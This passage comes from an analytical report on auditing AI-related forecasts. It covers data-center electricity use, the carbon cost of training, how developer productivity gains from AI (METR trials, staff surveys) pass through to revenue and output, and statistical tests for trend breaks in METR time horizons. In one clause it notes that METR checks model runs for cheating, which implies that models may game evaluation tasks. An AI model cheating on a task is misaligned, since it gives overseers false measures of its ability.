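The forecast's growth rate needs to be checked separately from its starting value. A rise from 13% to 50% of US electricity is a 3.8-fold increase, and the same increase from 3% would have reached about 12%. NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, puts data centers at about 2% of US electricity in 2010. That figure excludes desktop computers and telephone networks, so it doesn't show exactly how far off the forecast was, but the excluded equipment would have had to use another 48% for the forecast to be correct.

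The *Forbes* text gives a deadline of one decade, but later accounts changed it to two. IEEE Spectrum reports that Huber and Mills projected 30% to 50% in 20 years, and Berkeley Lab (2001) gives two decades as the original deadline for half the grid. An auditor should score the one-decade and two-decade versions separately.

### The plateau of the 2010s

Twenty years later, other analysts made the same error more plainly. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) cites several well-known claims that the world's data centers had doubled their energy use in a decade and would triple or quadruple it in the next. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) explains that analysts had scaled up an old estimate using a fast-growing indicator such as internet traffic or investment.

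Masanet and colleagues worked from the bottom up, estimating how many servers, storage drives and network devices each type of data center had, multiplying by the energy each device used, and adding cooling and other overhead. They measured work in compute instances, which are virtual computers that can share one physical server. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports that instances rose 6.5x between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose only from 194 to 205 TWh. Data Center Knowledge adds that the computing equipment alone went from 92 to 130 TWh, so readers can separate efficiency gains in the equipment from those in cooling and other overhead.

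| Term | Change, 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Computing work | 6.5x |
| Energy per unit of work | 0.22x |
| Building overhead (PUE from 2.1 to 1.6) | 0.75x |
| Electricity | 1.06x |

A forecaster who predicted work and overhead perfectly, but held energy per unit of work fixed, would have expected about 950 TWh in 2018, 4.6 times the actual figure. The claim that energy use had doubled implies about 390 TWh, or 1.9 times the actual figure. So the extrapolators had in effect allowed for some efficiency gains, but far less than occurred.

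Part of the efficiency gain could happen only once. Companies learned to run many programs on one server, so the number of servers rose just 30%. They also moved work from small in-house data centers, which hosted 79% of compute instances in 2010, to cloud companies' more efficient buildings, which hosted 89% by 2018.

Masanet and colleagues limited their forecast to the next doubling of computing work. They calculated that known efficiency measures could absorb it if companies and governments kept pushing for them. Masanet told Quartz that this doubling would take three to five years. Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* warned of sharp growth in energy use after that.

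The level of the plateau is less certain than its shape. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares an estimate of 196 TWh for 2020, credited to Masanet's group, with one of 400 TWh from the researcher Ralph Hintemann. Its author, who helped review 258 published estimates, considers only these two groups' global models credible.

### The footprint of training

AI researchers had a similar dispute over carbon emissions. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one Google architecture search, in which a computer tries out many model designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them Google employees, used the company's records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

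Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it used small test versions. This made their estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's efficient chips and data center account for the remaining factor of about five. On a log scale, about two-thirds of the error came from overestimating the computing work and a third from omitting efficiency.

Other writers then mistook the search for the training of a single model. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that training the model the search found emits 2.4 kilograms, so the estimate was now about 120,000 times too high.

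The 2022 paper also forecasts that the total footprint of training will level off and then shrink before 2030 if everyone chooses efficient model designs, chips made for AI, cloud data centers and places with clean electricity. In the paper's main example, these choices cut the energy needed to train a language model of fixed quality 83-fold in four years, and the emissions from training 747-fold. Machine learning used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in a sample week in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021.

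If machine learning keeps a steady share of a growing total, its energy use grows too, rather than plateauing. Google used 12.2 TWh in 2019 and 15.4 TWh in 2020, so at a constant share, machine learning's energy use rose 26%. But the range given for that share, 10% to 15%, is too wide to establish even this, since it is compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 89% rise.

Some of the savings were also hard to repeat. Cleaner electricity accounted for a factor of about nine in the 747-fold cut, but a developer already at the cleanest site cannot get that saving again by moving. Cloud data centers had a PUE of about 1.10, so eliminating all overhead would reduce their energy use by at most about 9%.

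In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the training energy of 234 models in Epoch AI's database. They used the number of chips and the length of the training run where developers had published both, and otherwise inferred chip-hours from training compute. Energy and emissions grew exponentially up to 2025, although the chips became exponentially more efficient. Emissions still rose in a simulation where electricity became 25% cleaner every year from 2019. They estimated that training GPT-4 used 32.8 million kilowatt-hours, about 25 times Patterson and colleagues' figure for GPT-3.

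Patterson and colleagues can answer that their forecast depended on everyone following the advice. But developers did adopt more efficient chips, and energy use rose anyway. Morand and colleagues see this as a sign of a rebound effect, but the increase alone doesn't show that efficiency gains caused it. Their sample covers about a quarter of the database and measures individual training runs rather than the total. The total has almost certainly risen, though, because developers were training more models and the largest runs used far more energy. For it to fall before 2030, the trend would now have to reverse sharply.

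### Efficiency since 2020

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. AI-focused data centers used 50% more, even though the energy needed per AI task had been falling by at least a factor of ten each year.

These figures are compatible because the tasks changed. The large AI companies reported three times as many users. If each user had kept doing the same number and kind of tasks, a tenfold fall in energy per task would have cut electricity use to 0.3 times its former level. For it to rise to 1.5 times that level instead, each user would have had to do five times as many tasks, or heavier ones. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. This calculation is rough because AI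 data centers also train models.

We can compare the two periods using Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips' computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year.

| | Work | Energy per unit of work, including overhead | Electricity | Pass-through from work to electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, per year, 2010–2018 | 1.26x | 0.80x | 1.01x | 0.03 |
| AI data centers, one recent year | 2.6x | 0.58x | 1.5x | 0.42 |

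The second row is approximate because chip capacity is not the same as work done and the two sources may not cover the same 12 months. But it suggests that efficiency improved faster than in the 2010s, and that computing work grew even faster. A forecaster who expected efficiency to keep cancelling growth would have predicted almost no rise in AI data centers' electricity use, while one who assumed the old improvement of 20% a year would have predicted about 2.1x, which is too high.

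### Did the corrections go too far?

Extending the 2010–2018 trend to 2025 gives about 215 TWh. The IEA's figure is 2.3 times that, so relying on the plateau would have produced a slightly larger error than the claimed doubling did. The comparison combines two different models, and some of the gap may come from differences in what they include. Joining Hintemann's 400 TWh for 2020 to the IEA's series would be meaningless, because data centers' electricity use would then seem to have hardly grown by 2024.

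Masanet and colleagues avoided this mistake by saying roughly when the plateau could end. Others were less careful. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues cited the 6% rise as reassurance and expected further savings as more work moved to the cloud. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report predicted flat demand in the United States, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*. In 2024 the lab estimated that the load had tripled in a decade. Most of that growth came late in the decade, since data centers still used only 1.9% of US electricity in 2018, according to *AI for AI* (2026).

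The old extrapolations may turn out to be only 1.2 to 1.6 times too high, even though they were wrong about the decade that had just ended. Tripling or quadrupling the supposed 390 TWh gives roughly 1,200 to 1,600 TWh by about 2030, and the IEA now projects 950 TWh.

Recent official forecasts have not been clearly too high or too low. In April 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centre electricity use would grow about 15% a year, to 945 TWh in 2030. It grew 17% in 2025, close to the projected rate, but one year is a weak test of a six-year forecast.

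In the United States, whether the projection for data centers looks too high or too low depends on which estimate of actual electricity use an auditor chooses. RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab* reports the laboratory's 2024 projection that data centers' share of US electricity would rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. At a steady growth rate, the share would be 5.2% to 6.6% in 2025. *AI for AI* puts the actual 2025 share at 4.8%, or just over 200 TWh, so the projection looks too high. But McCarthy (2026) reports an estimate of 313 TWh from the Energy Institute, an industry body, which would be about 7.5% and above the projected range for 2025. The Energy Institute may count more facilities than Berkeley Lab, in which case its 2025 figure should not be compared with a forecast that starts from Berkeley Lab's 2023 figure.

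Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. The lab's 2024 projection ended in 2028. Extending it to 2030 gives 7.9% to 17.9%, so the new range is mainly narrower, not a large upward revision. EPRI, an electricity research institute, did raise its 2030 forecast. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range of 9% to 17%, which is 60% above its earlier scenarios. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) cautions that the spread between such projections reflects different assumptions and is not a statistical confidence interval, so an auditor should not test these ranges for coverage.

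### Giving the offset its own forecast

An offsetting factor needs its own forecast, with a rate, a limit and an estimate of when it will reach that limit. Assuming that it will stay the same size is as risky as leaving it out. For example, reducing building overhead from a PUE of 2.1 to 1.6 saved 25% of energy use. Going from 1.6 to the 1.10 of cloud data centers would save about another 30%, leaving less than 10% to save. A forecaster who extended the first saving indefinitely would eventually predict that buildings use less energy than the computers inside them, which is impossible.

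Other limits are harder to establish. If cloud companies already hosted 89% of compute instances in 2018, the move to the cloud was nearly over, but Patterson and colleagues wrote that only 15% to 20% of workloads had moved by 2021 and saw plenty of room for further savings. The two figures evidently count different things, and a forecaster has to find out which one tracks energy use before relying on either. Energy per unit of work has no comparably simple floor, so forecasters need to remeasure its rate of change regularly.

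Today's forecasts for local power grids may omit a different offsetting factor: developers do not build everything they announce. *AI for AI* cites plans for roughly 100 gigawatts of data centers in Texas. Running constantly, they would use 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA projects for data centers worldwide in 2030. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that PJM, a large US grid operator, lowered its forecast of peak demand through 2032 after applying stricter rules to data center requests. California's energy commission makes separate allowances for the chance that a project goes ahead, how quickly it fills with computers, and how much of its requested power it will use. An auditor can later check each allowance against what happened.

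## Experiments and field data on how capability reaches work and the economy

Electricity records show how much computing people buy, but not how much work they get done with it. That depends on the share of their tasks that AI speeds up and on how much the remaining tasks limit their output. Forecasters who leave out these factors in effect assume that a tool that does one task four times as fast makes its users four times as productive.

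### Three models of pass-through

The simplest model covers one person's job. Let s be the share of working time that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which it does so. Work that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so

> total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half of a job four times as fast, the whole job goes 1.6 times as fast. Going from 4x to 8x on that half raises the overall speedup to just 1.78x, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double the overall speed, because the other half takes as long as before.

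This formula assumes that the job needs its two halves in fixed proportions. In many jobs, more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, and economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies this idea to AI researchers, whose work he divides into coding and everything else. If they always split their time in the best way, their uplift (the factor by which AI help speeds up their work) is

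> uplift = (s × k^(σ − 1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the first formula again, and as σ approaches 1 the result approaches k^s. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, like left and right shoes, and the slower task limits output. The gain then depends heavily on whether people can move to the slower task. The table shows the gain in output when half the work becomes four times as fast.

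| Elasticity σ | People can switch tasks | People cannot switch | Limit with infinitely fast AI, if people can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 1.0x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.6x | 4x |
| 1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | none |
| 2 | 2.5x | 2.3x | none |

In the top row, two separate teams gain nothing at all, because the slower team was already working at full capacity.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem for the whole economy. Under this theorem, a small improvement raises total productivity by the share of costs it affects multiplied by the proportional saving. If AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 5% of all costs, total costs fall by 1.5% and the same resources can produce about 1.5% more.

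The theorem is an approximation for small changes. If a 75% saving applies to half of all costs, the theorem gives a gain of 37.5%, whereas the first formula gives 60%. More seriously, the theorem gives a one-time rise in the level of output and leaves out any effect of AI on research. If AI also raised yearly productivity growth from 1% to 1.5%, output would be a further 5% higher after ten years.

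In these three models, the forecaster chooses how much work AI affects and how large the effect is. In *GATE*, the supply of compute determines both. More training and inference compute widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more inference compute puts more "digital workers" on each one. Tasks are always complements. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks. *GATE* describes this assumption as relatively aggressive and the alternative setting, in which nobody ever changes task, as extremely conservative.

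Growth can accelerate sharply in such a model because the affected share keeps rising. In the first formula, with a very fast AI, raising s from 50% to 90% raises output from 2x to 10x. In *GATE*, building chips and other capital quickly costs extra, but there is no delay while firms learn to use AI. The model also holds general productivity constant, so AI cannot speed up research outside computing, which could make its estimates too low. It produces no prices or wages for an auditor to compare with real ones.

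### METR's two trials

For METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured pass-through directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because people often write longer code with AI, so counting lines would have exaggerated the benefit.

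The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than the others (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the developers worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers were otherwise reasonable judges of their work, since their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

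Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The first formula has no term for new work of this kind:

> time for the job = (1 − s) + s/k + new work

If AI does 40% of a job twice as fast, it saves 20% of the original time. But if prompting and checking add 39% of the original time, the job takes 19% longer overall.

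Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from their result. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI could help them little. Developers new to a project, or starting a small one, might have gained a lot. Still, the experiment helped to lower *AI 2027*'s grade for research speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and in February 2026 reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speed of 1.22x, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, a speed of 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

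METR thinks these figures are probably too low. By then many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

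We can put a rough limit on the effect of the missing tasks. Suppose they would have filled 30% of the new recruits' time without AI, and the measured 4% saving applies to the rest. If AI did the missing tasks ten times as fast, the true overall speed would be 1.42x, and if it did them instantly, 1.49x. Even if AI did them instantly, the missing tasks would have to fill nearly half of the developers' time for the overall speed to reach 2x, which would still be far from *GATE*-style acceleration. We can't set a similar limit for the missing people, because nobody knows how much the keenest AI users would have gained.

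METR estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data and found effects between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

### Why staff surveys give larger numbers

Surveys of Anthropic's own staff show far larger gains. The AI Futures Project interprets them as showing a coding uplift of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, in spring 2026. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a geometric mean uplift of about 4x compared with having no AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a poll of 130 research staff in which the median answer was also about 4x.

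Part of the rise may come from changes in the surveys. The polls for the two previous models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and small groups of early users can easily differ from the wider staff. The models also improved over those months, and the company's published figures do not separate the two effects.

Workers who say AI makes them "four times as productive" could mean that this month's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is worth as much to the company as quadrupling everyone's hours, which is a much stronger claim. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on how the value question was worded.

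Both answers can be right for the same person. Someone might have spent 40 hours a week on essential work before using AI. With AI, the same work takes 30 hours, and the other ten go into dashboards and side projects that would have taken 80 hours by hand. All of this would have taken 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so the speed gain is 3x. But if the extra projects are worth only as much as 16 hours of essential work, the value gain is (40 + 16) ÷ 40, or 1.4x.

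In an August 2025 study of 132 of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they were tackling tasks they had previously neglected. Epoch AI has estimated how long AI-assisted code would take to write by hand, but notes that without AI, engineers would build less or build something else. The time saved is therefore an upper limit on the productivity gain.

People may also misjudge a quantity they understand. METR's employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could see public results for two of these respondents and concluded that both had overstated the value of their work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were not a random sample.

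| Source | Method | Speed or uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | randomized trial | 0.84x |
| the same developers | their own estimate | 1.25x |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | randomized trial, probably too low | 1.04x |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | randomized trial, probably too low | 1.22x |
| METR, spring 2026 | survey, value | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR, spring 2026 | survey, speed | 3x |
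| Anthropic, spring 2026 | staff survey | about 4x |

The dates explain some of the spread, since the trials tested models from 2025. The people also differ. Anthropic's engineers can use new models early and build their work around them. METR's volunteers were open-source developers, at first only from large, mature projects with strict review, and later from a wider mix that included smaller and newer projects. An auditor should therefore not treat 1.04x and 4x as competing estimates of the same quantity.

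The growth rate also depends on the method. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the gain, meaning uplift minus one. In the staff surveys, this rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, and Kokotajlo uses five. The group argues that a steady bias in the answers would leave the trend unchanged, which is true if staff always inflate the gain by the same factor. But if they inflate their overall speed by a factor of 1.5, as METR's first developers did, the true uplifts were 0.84x and 2.7x, so the gain starts below zero and has no doubling time.

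### Working backwards from the code

Auditors can use records of output as a check that does not rely on opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. According to The Next Web, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024.

Kwa used the eightfold rise in code output to estimate how much faster researchers work overall. If coding took half their time before AI and σ is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Other values of σ hardly change this estimate. If σ is 0.5, researchers shift time away from coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce that much code, and the uplift is 2.75x. If σ is 2, they spend more time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough, and the uplift is 2.91x.

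The same reasoning rules out a strict bottleneck. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double their code, because their other work could at most double. An eightfold rise would then be impossible, unless much of the extra code is of little use.

Some of it probably is. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and for AI speeding up important code less than unimportant code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x. His central figure is 2.5x, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

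The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI affects the result far more than σ does. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. With σ at 1, a share of 30% gives 1.9x and a share of 70% gives 4.3x, a range that covers most of the disagreement between the surveys. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

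Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic's system card puts the effect of the current 4x researcher uplift on overall progress below 2x, and estimates that reaching 2x would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If doubling the rate of progress takes a 40x uplift, the pass-through from uplift to progress is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or 0.19, and the current 4x uplift speeds up progress by only 1.3x.

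Kwa cites a higher pass-through of 0.55 from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. At 0.55, a 3.5x uplift is enough to double the pace of progress, so the 4x uplift from the staff survey would already have doubled it. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, largely because of AI, fits this higher pass-through better. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its own figure, so outsiders cannot find the source of the difference.

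### From capability to revenue

Revenue depends on what customers pay, so measuring it doesn't require imagining work without AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project fitted the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the ECI and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year, which implies that revenue grows 8.6x a year. The AI Futures Project expects slower growth and estimates the current rate at 5x to 7x a year.

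The fit works less well for individual companies. AI Futures Project estimated that the top American company led its nearest rivals by two months or less, so similar capability should have brought similar growth. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in late November 2026, or 2.5x, while the fit implies about 7x. Anthropic's rose from at most $10 billion to about $65 billion by September, or at least 6x, while the fit implies 5x. Much of the difference must come from which company customers chose.

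Other factors are also missing, as the group acknowledges. It helps to write revenue as

> revenue = spending on compute × share used to serve customers × revenue per dollar of serving compute

Capability is not a separate term, although better models help a company raise prices and attract investment. Suppose a company doubles its compute spending, raises the share used to serve customers from 30% to 45%, and increases its revenue per dollar of serving compute from $1.50 to $2. Its revenue quadruples. A fit with capability as the only input would attribute the entire increase to the ECI.

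The share used to serve customers cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 30% to 90% would triple revenue, as much as the fit predicts from seven ECI points, but would leave little room for further growth from this source. Profit margins can rise or fall, and the 2026 price war probably reduced them. Causation also runs both ways, because revenue pays for the chips that train the next model.

### Adoption, profits, jobs and output

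Outside the AI companies, many people use AI but few use it heavily. About a quarter of American businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. The Census Bureau's figure is lower than Gallup's, probably because the bureau counts a shop with three employees and a bank with thousands as one business each.

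The amount of work AI assists matters more for output than the number of users. By the measure Todd used to score forecasts, AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Combining that share with the savings found in the trials and surveys gives a rough version of Acemoglu's calculation.

| Saving on assisted work | Where the saving comes from | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | METR's trial, new recruits | 0.2% |
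| 18% | METR's trial, returning developers | 1.0% |
| 50% | METR's survey, value gain of 2x | 2.9% |
| 75% | Anthropic's staff survey, 4x | 4.3% |

These gains are probably too high, since they assume that labor is the only cost and that every occupation saves as much as programmers do. They also built up over several years. Spread over three years, the gain in the second row comes to about 0.3% a year, which would be hard to notice in national statistics. Large gains for some programmers are therefore consistent with the lack of a visible effect on GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $115 billion would be less than half a percent of American output even if every customer were American.

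In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as in the earlier survey. The flat share shows that the benefit has not spread to more companies, but it does not measure whether the effect grew at companies that already reported one.

Employment data are harder to interpret. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and suggests AI as a possible cause.

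The timing makes it doubtful that AI explains the whole gap. Two years after the decline began, AI tools were still slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. Companies might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million is the difference between a trend forecast and the actual number, so it would change if the trend started in a different year.

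### A lag or a lasting bottleneck

The effects are strongest inside the AI companies and weaken with distance from them. Code output and revenue there have grown several-fold in a year or two. Elsewhere, adoption is rising gradually, profits have barely responded, and any effect on total output is still too small to separate from ordinary variation. Two explanations are plausible, and they lead to very different forecasts.

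The weak effects may simply be delayed. Most firms have used AI agents for less than two years, and they need time to retrain people and reorganize work. METR's returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster within about a year, although only ten of the 16 came back and the intervals overlap. Looking back, respondents to METR's survey put their value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later. If this trend continues and spreads, the rest of the economy will follow the AI companies after a few years, and today's output figures will have been a poor guide to AI's eventual effect.

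On the other reading, some of the remaining work will hold output back for as long as people have to do it. Anthropic's system card supports this reading with examples from the company's own staff. One employee had Mythos Preview write a technical tutorial and asked it twice to check the facts, but still found errors afterwards. Staff listed verification, research taste and week-long ambiguous tasks among the model's weaknesses. In a survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, even though staff rated their own uplift at about 4x.

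The firms that have used AI longest offer the best test of whether a lag or a bottleneck is limiting its benefits. Their gains should keep growing with each new model if the problem is a lag, but level off while the models continue to improve if it is a bottleneck. Anthropic's code output has not leveled off. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. But code is an intermediate product, and nobody has published a comparable series for the value of what firms produce with AI.

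An auditor who can track only one thing should track the share of work that AI speeds up rather than the size of the speed-up. In the earlier example, AI does half of a job four times as fast, for an overall speed-up of 1.6x. Doubling AI's speed on that half would raise the overall speed-up to 1.78x, while extending the original fourfold speed-up to 80% of the job would raise it to 2.5x. A model that could reliably check its own work would extend it in this way.

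## Telling a change of trend from noise in capability data

When several new models score above a published trend line, the line may still be right. The models may have scored well by chance, or the evaluator may have changed the test. Otherwise progress has sped up, and every forecast based on the old rate is too low. An auditor usually has to decide from only a few recent data points.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/7), or 3.3, and the second by 2^(12/3.6), or 10. A forecast that uses the wrong rate is off by 3x after one year and more than 9x after two. A rate halfway between them on a log scale, about 5.7x a year, would be off by at most 1.8x after the first year. Todd hedged in roughly this way in early 2025.

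Waiting for more data helps, but slowly. After three months, projections from the two rates differ by only 1.3x, while METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, extended about a factor of two above and below its estimate.

### Fitting two slopes

The usual test fits a line that may bend once:

> y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀) + error

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, t is time in years and t₀ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so if c is zero a single line is enough. With n data points and a break date fixed in advance, the test statistic is

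> F = (S₁ − S₂) ÷ (S₂ ÷ (n − 3))

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors for the straight line and the bent one. Suppose 13 models give S₁ = 0.90 and S₂ = 0.50. Then F is 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8. Without a real break, F would exceed 4.96 only 5% of the time, so 8 looks like good evidence.

That threshold is valid only if the auditor picked the date without looking at the data. In practice, people put the break where they see a bend, or let a computer try every date and keep the best. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. To correct for this, the auditor can simulate thousands of series that have one slope and realistic noise, search each for its best break, and count how often F reaches 8. The auditor can also take the date from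 an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning models, or test the break on models released later.

The simulated noise should include the permanent shocks of the random-walk model, because data with such shocks often appear to change trend even when the underlying rate is constant.

Short records cause the opposite error. For n evenly spaced points over T years, with measurement errors of standard deviation σ, the standard error of a slope is about σ√12 ÷ (T√n). Halving the record halves both T and n, which multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. Epoch AI ran break tests on four capability measures and found acceleration in three. The fourth, WeirdML V2, tests unusual machine learning tasks. A single line fitted its results, but the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics,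 where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Total growth can also speed up because faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized 8x early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. If a company growing 3.5x a year has 90% of the revenue and one growing 10x has the rest, the total grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Fitting a separate trend to each company shows whether its own growth has sped up.

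### How METR's doubling time changed

METR runs a model six times on each task and checks the results for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). A line through the logarithms of h for successive models gives the doubling time.

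In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The table shows the doubling time before and after the change, and the annual growth each implies.

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6x a year) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6x) | 131 days (6.9x) |
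| Since 2024 | 109 days (10x) | 89 days (17x) |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Later start dates give faster growth in both columns, which suggests a real acceleration. But switching to the new tasks also raised the measured rate, even though most of the models were the same. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's estimate is therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 59 times on the new ones, a doubling every 3.6 months. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

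The latest figure, 3.6 months, comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR had already measured in January for models since 2024. Each estimate depends on its start date and its tasks, so the fall from seven months to 3.6 is not a series of accelerations.

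The November update uses harder tasks and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. Comparing these two figures would give growth of only 5x in a year, half the rate METR reports. An auditor should therefore compare horizons measured on the same set of tasks.

Precision also falls as models improve. The 50% point is easy to locate when a model fails many of the longer tasks, but harder when it solves nearly everything, because there are few failures to fit the curve to. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress, which is too wide to tell from this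 one model whether the trend had changed. By May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It had also corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes.

### The critics of time horizons

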